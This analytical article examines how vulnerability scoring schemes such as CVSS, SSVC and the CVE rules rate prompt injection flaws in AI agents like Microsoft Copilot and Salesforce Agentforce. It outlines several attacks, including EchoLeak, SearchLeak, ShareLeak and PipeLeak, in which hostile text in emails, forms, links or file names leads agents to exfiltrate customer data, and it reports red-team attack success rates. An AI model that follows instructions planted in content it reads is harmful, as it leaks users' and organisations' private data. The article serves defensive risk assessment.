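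Help Net Security also called the researchers independent, but all three lead authors work at Adversa AI, which leads the project and sells security for AI agents. Other contributors come from NIST, OWASP, Cisco and elsewhere. Adversa AI benefits when buyers believe that agents are badly defended. The published weights and formulas reduce this concern, since anyone can recalculate a score. But the inputs are judgements based on documents about each agent's default settings, and Adversa AI says the assessment is not a penetration test.

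### When nearly every agent fails

A test that 98 of 100 agents fail is almost useless for choosing between them. It gives a buyer about 0.14 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a test that half fail.

The problem also affects the attack surface score. Adversa AI gives every agent with the trifecta at least 4.8 and treats 5 as the line between a low and a high attack surface. Of the 100 agents, 49 score below 5. At most two of those 49 can lack the trifecta, so if the count and the minimum use the same definition of the trifecta, at least 47 agents score between 4.8 and 5.

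The defence score separates agents better. Among agents with a high attack surface, Neelou and colleagues put 40 in the group with weak defences and only 11 in the group with strong ones. About half of those 11 come from established business platforms, where the agent inherits existing access rules and audit systems.

Blast radius ought to be the most useful dimension for this position, since it measures what an attacker gains. Adversa AI calculates it from six factors: code execution, file access, network access, credentials, autonomous action and the ability to deploy software. None of them directly measures how sensitive the readable data is. Adversa AI also reports that tool execution explains 76% of the variation in blast radius, but this is partly because the tool execution score covers running code, file access and exposed credentials, which are three of the six factors.

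The profile of the consumer version of Microsoft Copilot shows how hard the combined results are to interpret. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Agent Security Risks* gives it the full trifecta, a blast radius of 1.88, which is Low, and an overall score of 1.88, which is Critical. The trifecta finding relies on the business version's access to company email, while the blast radius covers only the consumer version. The overall score has a different problem. If A is attack surface, B blast radius and D defence controls, the formula is

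overall score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

Copilot has a defence score of exactly 7, so the fraction equals one and the overall score equals the blast radius. A higher overall score is better, because Adversa AI designed it to reward capability that has matching defences. Doubling Copilot's blast radius and changing nothing else would therefore improve its rating from Critical to High. A buyer who wants to know how bad a successful attack would be needs the blast radius, not the overall score.

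The trifecta is more useful after the purchase, because the 98% figure describes agents in their default settings and the customer can often remove one of the three properties. Neelou and colleagues recommend focusing on permissions and outbound traffic, since a company can enforce limits on both without relying on the model. They also advise scoring each agent twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer configures it.

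### SSVC and the EchoLeak entry

A deployment can also affect how urgently its owner should respond to a flaw. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which OWASP is adapting for agents, is a decision tree for deciding how urgently to respond. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which later developed its own version, according to CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*.

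An analyst using the version in CISA (2022) answers four questions:

- **Exploitation:** is there no sign of attacks, a public method of attack, or evidence of active attacks?
- **Automatable:** can an attacker reliably automate every step from finding targets to exploiting them?
- **Technical impact:** does the attacker gain partial or total control of the vulnerable component, or see some or all of the information on it?
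- **Mission and well-being:** is the effect on essential functions and on people low, medium or high?

The answers lead to one of four outcomes. Track means fixing the flaw in the normal update cycle, and Track\* adds closer monitoring. Attend means fixing it sooner than usual and involving supervisors, and Act means fixing it as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders.

CISA assessed EchoLeak on 14 June 2025, three days after the CVE became public. Its entry, in the GCVE database, is exploitation none, automatable yes, technical impact total. The entry contains no outcome, because CISA publishes only these three answers for each CVE and leaves the fourth to the organisation that uses the product. The tree gives these results:

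| Exploitation | Automatable | Technical impact | Mission low | Mission medium | Mission high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Total (EchoLeak) | Track | Track | Attend |
| None | Yes | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| Public method | Yes | Total | Track | Track\* | Attend |
| Active | Yes | Total | Attend | Act | Act |

Most organisations thus did not need to treat a flaw that Microsoft scored 9.3 as especially urgent. That seems reasonable when no attacks are known, and customers had no patch to install because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers. But the second row is awkward for anyone who wants to rate access, because the outcome would have been the same at every mission level if EchoLeak had given attackers only partial control.

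"Automatable" fits EchoLeak because an attacker could send the same email to any number of addresses and nobody had to click. CISA did not rate all prompt injection as automatable. For a 2025 flaw in the code platform GitLab that let an attacker extract a private issue, the CIRCL listing shows CISA's ratings as "none" for exploitation, "no" for automatable and "total" for technical impact.

CISA's choice of "Exploitation: none" is more debatable, though defensible. Its middle value, a public method, also covers flaws with a well-known exploitation technique, and hiding instructions in an email is well known. OWASP makes a similar assumption in AIVSS. But EchoLeak also had to get past Microsoft's injection filter, which took more than a generic hidden instruction.

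A more important limitation of the value "total" is that CISA defines it relative to the vulnerable component. Under CERT/CC's *Gathering Information About Technical Impact*, the impact is total if the attacker can trigger every action the component can perform, so an agent with tight permissions can get the same value as one with excessive permissions. The mission question doesn't capture this difference in access, because CISA bases it on how much the organisation depends on the product and on harms such as injury or mass bankruptcy. SSVC therefore considers a deployment's importance much more than its access.

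CISA also records how hard a flaw is to mitigate, but this does not affect the outcome. Cutting an agent's permissions would count as a workaround, and a difficult one if it left the agent unable to do its job.

### The mail assistant under each method

The table uses the three configurations from the earlier comparisons. The SSVC column is for a case with no known attacks and a company that depends heavily on the assistant, so the mission value is high.

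| What the assistant can read | How it sends mail | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | AIRQ blast radius | SSVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All company files | Unprompted | Fail | Fail | 3.0, Medium | Attend |
| One mailbox | Unprompted | Fail | Fail | 2.6, Low | Attend |
| One mailbox | After approval | Pass | Pass | 1.0, Low | Track\* |

Removing access to the company's files changes neither pass-or-fail result, just as it left Microsoft's severity rating unchanged. The approval step accounts for the whole difference. On Willison's test, the narrow assistant passes only if its drafts cannot load outside images or display links to the user, since either could send data out before anyone approves anything.

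For the blast radius scores, an assistant that sends mail unprompted is assumed to get 3 out of 4 for network access and 3 for autonomous action. Giving it read-only access to the company's files adds just 1 point on the file factor. Even the maximum for file access would raise its score only to 4.1, which is still Medium, although an attacker could take everyone's salary details.

In SSVC, the approval step is a barrier to automation, so the narrow assistant is rated "no" for Automatable, while the other two are rated "yes". The attacker can still trigger everything the narrow assistant does, which is reading and drafting, so the technical impact is total in all three cases. If the mission level is medium or low, all three are rated Track. If the analyst decides that hostile email is a public method, all three have the same outcome at every mission level.

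These ratings also assume that the model will fail but that the person who approves the drafts will not. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and Neelou and colleagues point out that the agent often chooses what the approver sees. If the user approves one malicious draft in ten, the narrow assistant's expected loss is $1,000 per successful manipulation, which is a large reduction from $10,000 but not the clean pass shown in the table.

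### Whether the model's resistance should count

Some models are harder to manipulate than others, and this position doesn't account for the difference. Suppose two vendors sell the wide assistant with identical access. Hostile emails succeed against one product once in a hundred attempts and against the other once in ten thousand. The second product's expected loss is a hundred times smaller, yet both fail the same tests, so a vendor gets no credit for making its model more resistant. The assumption can also rule out worthwhile products. If one hostile email in a million succeeded, the wide assistant's expected loss would be $1 per hostile email, which many companies would accept.

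Some vendors already act on the belief that resistance to manipulation matters. On several paid plans, Anthropic's coding agent defaults to "auto mode", in which it works without asking the user to approve each step. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, took this as a sign of real confidence. Meta says its rule applies only until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. It is also studying whether a second AI agent could do the approving, because human approval is impractical for agents that run in the background. The first agent would then satisfy the rule only as reliably as the second resisted manipulation.

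Defenders of the rule reply that attack success rates are averages over past attempts, while an attacker needs only one message that works. That message may then work on every customer of the same product. The rate can also change whenever the vendor updates the model, whereas an assistant without permission to open the file store cannot leak from it, however the model behaves. In August 2026 Willison discussed a case, described by the researcher Johann Rehberger, in which auto mode's safety check let a malicious program start and then blocked the agent's attempt to stop it. Willison agreed with Rehberger that agents likely to face attackers belong in a sandbox with restricted network access. However, the case provides little evidence about resistance to prompt injection because, as Willison later accepted, the model had not followed any hostile instructions from the website.

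How much the objection matters depends on the decision. A company that has chosen its model and is setting permissions can assume that manipulation succeeds. The wide configuration's expected damage is a hundred times the narrow one's at any success rate, because the rate is the same for both and cancels out. A company choosing between products, or deciding whether to deploy one at all, needs an estimate of the rate.

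SSVC contains a possible compromise. CISA counts the technical impact as partial if the attacker has only a small chance of gaining total control and cannot reasonably make enough attempts to overcome the odds. An attacker needs about 300 independent emails for a 95% chance of success against the less resistant of the two products, which may go unnoticed. The same chance against the more resistant product takes about 30,000 emails, which a mail filter might well stop.

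## How hard is it to manipulate the model?

An attack that needs 30,000 emails is much harder to carry out than one that needs 300, but few ratings record the difference. Microsoft's AI table mentions ease of exploitation without giving it a weight, and the tests based on access assume that manipulation succeeds. AIVSS raises the score when a model's behaviour is unpredictable, while CVSS may lower it, because a vulnerability is harder to exploit when attacks often fail.

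### Complexity when an attack works only sometimes

In version 3.1, FIRST tells analysts to choose low complexity if the attacker "can expect repeatable success". Complexity is high if success "cannot be accomplished at will" and takes measurable effort to prepare or carry out. An injection that works once in a hundred emails fits neither description well. The attacker can't make any particular email succeed, which suggests high complexity, but sending email takes so little effort that the attacker can expect one to succeed eventually, which suggests low complexity.

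CVSS version 2 had a middle value for "somewhat specialized" conditions, according to CERT/CC's *Attack Complexity*. An attack that works one time in five might have fit that value, but later versions dropped it.

Version 4.0 accounts for luck better, through its attack requirements metric. FIRST says attack complexity in this version "does not relate to the amount of time or attempts" an attacker needs, but an attack that depends on attack requirements "may succeed only occasionally" unless the attacker overcomes them. Models usually choose each token partly at random, which is close enough to FIRST's example of a race between two processes to justify rating attack requirements as "present".

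Defences are harder to classify. A filter that scans incoming mail for hostile instructions is a security measure, so an attack that has to evade it should be rated as high complexity in version 4.0. Training a model to ignore such instructions also has a security purpose, but it makes each attack less likely to succeed, so an attacker may need more attempts, and FIRST excludes the number of attempts from this metric.

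FIRST also tells analysts to assume that the attacker already knows the flaw and the product's default defences, which favours a rating of Low. The three months that researchers spent finding EchoLeak don't count. The rating depends on how reliably the finished email works, so an email that gets past the filter every time has low complexity however hard it was to write. A vendor that, like OpenAI, accepts only attacks that work at least half the time will mostly be scoring attacks that somebody has already refined.

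EchoLeak's score depends heavily on this choice. Rating attack complexity as high changes one factor in the version 3.1 formula from 0.77 to 0.44, which lowers exploitability from 3.9 to 2.2. Rating user interaction as required changes another factor from 0.85 to 0.62, which on its own lowers exploitability from 3.9 to 2.8. The table applies both changes to the two published vectors.

| Attack complexity | User interaction | Microsoft's scope and impact | NVD's scope and impact |
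|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 9.3, Critical (published) | 7.5, High (published) |
| Low | Required | 8.2, High | 6.5, Medium |
| High | None | 7.5, High | 5.9, Medium |
| High | Required | 6.9, Medium | 5.3, Medium |

Rating the attack complexity as High would by itself lower Microsoft's score by 1.8 points, as much as using the NVD's ratings for scope and integrity would. Both changes together would move the flaw from Critical to Medium, although the email and the stolen data would be the same.

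Microsoft has used three of the four combinations in the last column for other Copilot flaws. It rated one as low complexity with no user interaction, for a score of 7.5 (Lutra Security, *CVE-2026-26164*, 2026). It rated another as high complexity with user interaction required, for a score of 5.3 (Lutra Security, *CVE-2026-24299*, 2026). A third also requires user interaction but has low complexity, and scores 6.5 (Exploit Intel, *CVE-2026-42827*, 2026). Microsoft describes the second and third in the same words, as a command injection that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network, so an outsider can't tell from the descriptions why it rated one attack as more complex.

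### From one attempt to many

Instead of choosing between two labels, a tester can attack a model repeatedly and report the attack success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. So

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

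With p at 1% and k at 100, this gives the 63% from the mail assistant example.

Real attempts do not follow this formula closely. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections, and The Decoder reported the results for one, ten and a hundred attempts:

| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted from the single-attempt rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
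| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The likely reason is that 4.7% is an average over easy and hard targets. Suppose attacks never succeed in half of the test scenarios and succeed 2% of the time in the other half. The average success rate is 1%. If every scenario had that rate, an attacker who made a hundred attempts at each would succeed at least once in about 63% of them. In this example the attacker succeeds in only about 43%, because repeated attempts don't help in the resistant half.

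Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who sees why one message failed can write a better one, and the formula doesn't account for this learning. A company that wants to estimate its own risk therefore needs to measure the attack success rate over several different numbers of attempts, because a single-attempt rate could lead it to overestimate or underestimate the danger.

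### What testers measured in 2026

Test results vary widely, even for a single model. Anthropic's February tests of Claude Opus 4.6 included an agent that operates a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt to manipulate this agent succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by 200 attempts, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. SuperAlign reports that all 200 attempts failed against the same model in a constrained coding environment.

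A benchmark called LivePI produced an even wider spread in May by changing how the hostile text reached the model. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)* (2026) lists results for five models, with email attacks succeeding 2% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 20% against OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Group chat attacks succeeded every time against all five (Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)* (2026)). The group chat test had only 15 cases, but a true rate much below 80% would be unlikely to produce 15 successes in a row. An analyst scoring "prompt injection against Opus 4.6" could therefore cite rates from 0% to 100%.

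Later models did much better on most tests. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a benchmark of 19 scenarios. Single attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time against Anthropic's Mythos Preview and about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's rate was still close to zero after a hundred attempts, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*. For Anthropic's Fable 5 as a coding agent, Digital Applied (2026) gives the success rate of attacks that adapted to the model's responses. The Decoder reports results for Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna).

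| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | 19 scenarios, Gray Swan and UK AI Security Institute | 1 | 0.1% |
| Fable 5 (June) | Coding agent, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 (July) | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not reported | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 (August) | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | Average over attempts | 2.94% to 3.77% |

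The rows can't be used to rank the models, because the attackers, tasks and numbers of attempts differ. Small gaps within one test may not mean much either. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Mythos 5 scored 2.6% and Fable 5 scored 2.8%, although Anthropic treats Mythos 5's results in this area as applying to Fable 5 too. If that 0.2-point gap is noise, some of Opus 5's 0.6-point lead over Mythos 5 could be too.

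The attacker's skill can matter more than any of this. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, then gave it and human testers the same indirect injection tasks against GPT-5.1. The humans succeeded in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. A company relying on the human result would have badly underestimated what a better attacker could do.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, but that test closely resembles the model's training. The rates for indirect attacks are probably a better guide to how well an agent would resist attacks in strangers' emails, though TechRepublic points out that they come from attempts in OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the probability of a breach in a real product.

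A model that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. If a browser agent were vulnerable in 2.3% of scenarios like those in the Opus 5 test, a sample of 129 would still contain no successful attacks about one time in twenty. By the same standard, the 6,000 failed injection attempts in a larger public challenge would be consistent with a success rate of up to 0.05% per attempt. Both calculations assume that the next attacker is no better than the previous ones. Willison (2026), discussing the challenge, said that the training vendors now give their models seems to make attacks much harder, but advised against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage.

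These benchmark rates average over many attacks, most of which fail, but an analyst scoring a CVE is usually rating one attack that somebody has made to work. A model that resists 99.9% of attempts can still have a flaw with low attack complexity if the report describes a message that reliably gets through. The benchmark rates are more useful for estimating how long it will take somebody to find another such message.

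### Why a fixed score goes out of date

FIRST intends the base score to stay constant over time and across customers, but the difficulty of manipulating a model varies on both counts. According to TechRepublic, one technique that OpenAI tested, presenting the model with fake reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. An analyst could fairly have called the attack's success "repeatable" on the older model, but the same vector would overstate how easy the attack is on the newer one.

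Even comparisons between models go out of date quickly. In June, Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. Opus 5 beat it in July, and in September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model on the external indirect injection benchmark. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A score can become too low as well as too high. GPT-5.1 became easier to manipulate in practice when GPT-Red arrived, although the model hadn't changed. An agent's score would then be too low if its vendor had rated an attack as highly complex because human testers seldom got it to work.

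Differences between customers cause a similar problem. Two companies can build the same mail assistant on the same framework but connect it to different models, and on LivePI's email test the attack success rate could be 2% or 20% depending on the model. In principle, CVSS lets customers account for this by overriding the attack complexity value in the environmental metrics. A customer who chose the model can test it and set the value accordingly, but with a hosted product such as Copilot, the vendor can replace the model or adjust a filter at any time, and the customer may not know that an old test no longer applies.

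### Whether a question to the assistant counts as interaction

The first version of CVSS rated an attack as complex if the victim had to open an email. Later versions gave user interaction its own metric, which has proved as hard to apply to agents as complexity. Many attacks take effect only when the user asks the assistant an ordinary question. The assistant searches for relevant material, finds the attacker's email and follows the instructions in it. The attack depends on the user's question, although the attacker did not request it.

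In *Reprompt* (2026), Dolev Taler of Varonis says that EchoLeak needs a prompt from the user, while the Reprompt attack does not. Microsoft and the NVD nevertheless both scored EchoLeak as needing no user interaction.

Read literally, version 3.1 seems to call for "required" rather than "none". FIRST's test is whether another user, or a process that a user starts, "must participate in some manner", and a person who types a question has started the process that leaks the data. Microsoft's score would then be 8.2. The argument for "none" is that employees ask an assistant questions all day, so needing one of them to do so hardly limits the attacker. Lowering the score by a full point because the victim used the product normally may understate the danger.

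Version 4.0 handles this better because it divides interaction into passive and active. FIRST counts visiting a web page that an attacker has altered as passive, because the visitor does nothing unusual and doesn't override any protection. Asking an assistant a question that happens to make it retrieve a hostile email is very similar. A zero-click attack, which only requires the victim to use the system normally, can therefore still count as passive interaction in version 4.0, rather than no interaction. An attack on the wide mail assistant needs no interaction in any version, because the assistant processes each message as it arrives and sends replies unprompted. If it read mail only when its user asked for a summary, passive would be the better value.

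In Reprompt, the victim clicks a link instead of asking a question, and Copilot immediately runs the instruction in the link. The attack affected only the consumer version of Copilot.

FIRST's closest example to such a link is reflected cross-site scripting, in which a web application runs code that arrives in the victim's own request, often through a crafted link. FIRST lists this under active interaction, so version 4.0 would probably rate EchoLeak as passive and Reprompt as active, which makes Reprompt the harder attack. Taler makes the opposite comparison, arguing that Reprompt is important partly because the user doesn't have to enter a prompt.

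Which attack is harder in practice depends on the victim. An attacker who needs the victim to ask a question can send one email and wait, but the victim may never ask the right one. If the attack needs a click instead, the attacker has to persuade someone to click but can choose when to try, and a genuine Microsoft address makes the persuasion easier.

### SearchLeak, rated Medium, High and Critical

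SearchLeak, which Varonis disclosed in June 2026, worked much like Reprompt but against the business version of Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) calls it a one-click attack, and *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* (McCann, 2026) describes three weaknesses that the attacker used in sequence. A link carried an instruction into Copilot's search function, Copilot's output triggered a web request before one of its protections took effect, and a Microsoft service that Copilot was allowed to contact passed the data on. The attacker could get emails, sign-in codes, meeting notes and any file that the victim could open.

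| Rating | Result | User interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's severity label | Critical | No reason given |
| Microsoft's CVSS 3.1 score | 6.5, Medium | Required |
| NVD's CVSS 3.1 score | 7.5, High | None |
| Microsoft's AI table, applied as written | Important | One click |

Microsoft's record for the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, contains both the Critical label and the Medium score. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails, Files* (2026) reported that the CVSS scores were lower than the label and differed from each other. TechRadar wrongly reported that Microsoft had rated the flaw "10/10 critical", an easy mistake for a reader who knows that Critical starts at 9.0 on the CVSS scale.

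User interaction accounts for the whole gap between Microsoft's score of 6.5 and the NVD's 7.5. Microsoft counted the victim's click as user interaction, while the NVD assessed the attack as needing none, as Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) explains. Microsoft's value is better because FIRST defines interaction as "required" when the victim must take some action before the attack can work, and following a link is such an action. The NVD's choice is perhaps understandable, because Microsoft's one-sentence public description doesn't mention a click. vuln.today's *Microsoft 365 Copilot CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a largely automated analysis, called the NVD's vector odd for a Copilot flaw and advised readers to check it against Microsoft's advisory.

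The same page gives its own rating of 6.8, with no user interaction and with complexity set to high because a reliable injection is hard to write. FIRST assumes a well-informed attacker, which weakens that reasoning. Microsoft's choice of low complexity is easier to defend if the finished link worked every time. The rating would be more debatable under version 4.0. The attack had to evade protections, which points to high complexity, and it had to beat one of them on timing, which resembles FIRST's race condition.

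Microsoft's Critical label is the hardest of the ratings to explain. Microsoft recorded in its vector that the attack needs a click, which should have made the flaw Important under the company's AI table. Microsoft may have used a different row, because the record classifies the flaw as command injection leading to information disclosure and does not mention inference manipulation. It may also have followed the Windows bug bar, which treats clicking a link as normal use. Or it may have given more weight to the amount of data within reach than to the click. The record doesn't include a reason, so these are guesses.

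A Copilot flaw with a higher CVSS score can also have a lower severity label. Action1's *CVE-2026-26133* lists another information disclosure flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot as Important with a score of 7.1. SearchLeak has a lower score but a higher label, so a security team that sorted the two flaws by score would address them in the opposite order from a team that sorted by label.

Microsoft fixed SearchLeak on its own servers, so neither team would have had anything to install. McCann notes that the fix closed one route but that Copilot still has the same difficulty telling instructions from data. Copilot can also still open everything its user can, though a customer can change that access.

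## Is excessive access the vendor's flaw or the customer's configuration?

Customers can restrict what an agent can access, so a vendor can argue that wide access is the customer's choice and that its product has no flaw. CVSS does little to settle this argument because analysts calculate a base score only after somebody has accepted that a vulnerability exists. They also assume the configuration the attack needs, whether it is the default or one that only a few customers have chosen.

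### One base score in two companies

A customer whose configuration differs from the one the vendor scored can correct the score with the environmental metrics. Suppose a law firm and a furniture shop both buy the mail assistant, and its vendor publishes a flaw with a score of 9.3, based on the wide configuration. The law firm uses that configuration, but the shop uses the narrow one. The shop's analyst can replace the base values with those for the narrow configuration, which lowers the score to 4.3.

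Each company can also state how much confidentiality matters to it. In version 3.1, a High requirement multiplies the confidentiality loss by 1.5 and a Low one halves it. The law firm chooses High because it holds its clients' secrets, while the shop chooses Low. The table also shows the score each company would get with the other's configuration.

| Company | Wide access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
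| Law firm, High requirement | 10.0, Critical | 5.0, Medium |
| Furniture shop, Low requirement | 7.6, High | 3.6, Low |

The same flaw therefore scores 10.0 for the law firm and 3.6 for the shop, although both see 9.3 in the public record. Access explains more of the gap than the value of the data does. Narrowing access lowers the law firm's score by 5.0 points and the shop's by 4.0, while the difference in requirements accounts for 2.4 points when access is wide and 1.4 when it is narrow.

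There seem to be no public figures on how many organisations rescore flaws like this, but the workload is a good reason not to. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) gives an average of 174 new CVEs a day early in the year, and the total O'Flaherty reported for mid-September works out to about 260 a day. A company can ignore flaws in products it doesn't use, but to rescore the rest it has to know how each product is set up.

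Some companies would rather install the patch than debate whether a flaw is exploitable. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Chris Nims of Capital One said that this debate can take engineers longer than the fix. That preference makes sense for ordinary software but is less convincing for prompt injection, where the customer's main remedy is to cut permissions and rescoring the flaw shows how much that would help.

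### Which settings can earn a CVE

Defaults matter much more when a numbering authority decides whether a flaw is a vulnerability at all. Until August 2026 the CVE Program simply told authorities that insecure default settings should count. Critics of that rule objected that "insecure" is subjective, and that vendors might make worse design choices just to avoid a CVE. The revised rule is more detailed:

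- An authority should count a default setting as a vulnerability if it enables direct exploitation, or if it leads to security behaviour that is surprising or poorly documented.
- It may decide otherwise if the default is widely known and consistently well documented.
- It should not count a change from the default that an authorised user made, as long as the change is well documented or commonly understood.

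If the mail assistant ships with wide access, a stranger can exploit the default configuration by email, and the vendor should issue a CVE. If it ships with narrow access and an administrator follows the manual to widen it, the vendor has a good argument for not issuing one. Yet the flaw would score 9.3 under CVSS in both cases, because the wide configuration is reasonable. A customer who widened the access could therefore have a Critical flaw that never appears in the CVE list.

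Another rule affects the first condition, model manipulation. Bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique does not normally count as a vulnerability. Filters for hostile instructions fit that description, so a message that evades one would probably not get a CVE by itself. The researcher has to show what the agent then does, which depends on its access.

The CVE rules can also leave a gap when customers build agents on a vendor's platform. When a product is vulnerable because of how it uses another product's functions, the number of CVEs depends on whether those functions can be used securely. If they can, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own CVE. If they can't, a single CVE covers all the affected products. A vendor could argue that its platform can be used securely and that the customer built the agent badly. But most companies build agents for their own use,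 and those agents aren't included in the CVE list, so neither the platform nor the agent would have a CVE.

The CVE Program has only limited guidance written for AI. Its AI working group surveyed how to define AI vulnerabilities, got "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025), and later drafted its playbook on prompt injection. In 2026 the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* set terms for AI companies that want to assign CVEs to flaws they find in other people's software. Under these terms, they should not assign a CVE if the vulnerable installation is unsupported or has no real security relevance. The pilot also suggests asking whether "the functionality should not have been exposed in the default configuration". The same question would suit the companies' own agents well, though the pilot doesn't cover them.

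Authorities that still cannot decide should assign a CVE, so that the problem at least has a name. This favours recording doubtful agent flaws, although the undecided authority is often the vendor.

### ShareLeak and PipeLeak

Two attacks published on 15 April 2026 come close to a controlled comparison. Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) reports that Capsule Security, a start-up, found both and announced them as it launched a product to prevent such attacks. Capsule had a commercial interest in making them sound serious, but both vendors acknowledged the problem.

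ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio, which Microsoft's customers use to build agents. The attacker typed instructions into an ordinary form on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing files and lists inside a company. The agent read the form, collected customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from the SharePoint lists it could reach, and emailed them out. PipeLeak affected Agentforce, the agent platform of Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer records. The attacker typed instructions into a public sales enquiry form, and the agent emailed out customer records in bulk.

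| | ShareLeak | PipeLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Model manipulation | Text in a SharePoint form | Text in a public enquiry form |
| Access | Customer lists and email | Customer records and email |
| Employee's part | None, on Microsoft's vector | Asks the agent to process the enquiry |
| CVE at disclosure | CVE-2026-21520, scored 7.5 | None |

The employee's role could justify a lower score for PipeLeak. Requiring user interaction would reduce the score from 7.5 to 6.5 if the rest of Microsoft's vector stayed the same. But this requirement doesn't explain why one flaw has a CVE and the other doesn't, since many flaws with CVEs need a user to do something.

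CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that Salesforce accepted the prompt injection was real but called the data exfiltration route "configuration-specific". Customers could already require a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule replied that manual approval defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent and the deeper problem was insecure defaults.

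Salesforce later changed the default to require human confirmation for emails that agents send, and said it had "remediated the specific scenario described", according to Claw Times (2026). This weakens its earlier position, because customers who had left the approval setting alone were exposed. Customers may still have had to give the agent its email tool, so the configuration argument still partly holds. Under the current CVE rules, though, other authorities should accept that a vulnerability exists if the vendor changes a default to address it.

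The configuration argument can also be a reason to publish. Under the rules, an authority should disclose a vulnerability and assign a CVE if people other than the vendor need to act or assess their risk. If an Agentforce customer's safety depended on an optional setting, that customer needed to know about it.

Microsoft accepted ShareLeak as a flaw in its own product, even though customers decide which lists and tools their agents get. It patched the service in January, and customers had nothing to install. Claw Times reported that the patch did not fully stop the theft. CSO Online's account doesn't support this. It describes data leaving after Microsoft's safety mechanisms had flagged the attack, but does not say that this happened after the patch.

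The CVE Program's official entry, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), describes the flaw in one sentence, as letting an attacker without an account view sensitive information over a network. It does not mention the form, the agent's email tool or the lists the agent could read. CVE records can include the configurations in which a flaw matters, and the pilot for AI companies encourages this, but Microsoft entered only a general scenario. Capsule explained the attack nearly three months later, and until then customers could not tell from the entry which permissions to cut.

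Microsoft also filled in environmental values that FIRST leaves to customers. It set the confidentiality requirement to High and the integrity and availability requirements to Low. These values raise the score from 7.5 to 9.3, or to 8.1 after reductions for an official fix and the absence of known attack code. The entry displays only the base score, so few readers will notice. STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists Microsoft's severity label as Critical. That would fit the 9.3, but it may well be a coincidence, because Microsoft's AI table rates any theft of another user's data that requires no click as Critical.

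Microsoft has continued to issue CVEs for agents it hosts. It assigned three to the ReLeak attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). In early December, one was public with a score of 8.6 and the other two were still reserved, although Microsoft had patched the flaws in November. Hosting a service therefore doesn't prevent a vendor from issuing a CVE for it, so Salesforce's decision on PipeLeak must have had another reason.

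### When the user has trusted the folder

The configuration argument is harder to dismiss when the user has answered a security question. The security company Tenable found that GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, adds the names of a project's files to the model's input, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a file name. In Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the assistant followed such an instruction and ran a program that sent a file's contents to an outside server.

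Tenable rated the flaw Medium and noted that the attack did not work every time. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, decided in October 2025 that it was not a vulnerability and would not be fixed. Microsoft said the behaviour matched the intended design of Workspace Trust, the editor feature that asks users whether they trust a folder before code in it can run freely. Microsoft's Windows rule on combining a flaw with by-design behaviour doesn't help Tenable, because Microsoft denies that there is a flaw.

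Microsoft's position has some logic. A developer who trusts a folder has agreed that programs in it may run, so an attacker who can add files to it already has other ways to do harm. Google's score of 10.0 for the Gemini CLI flaw is consistent with this view, because Gemini CLI trusted the folder by default, without the user deciding to trust it.

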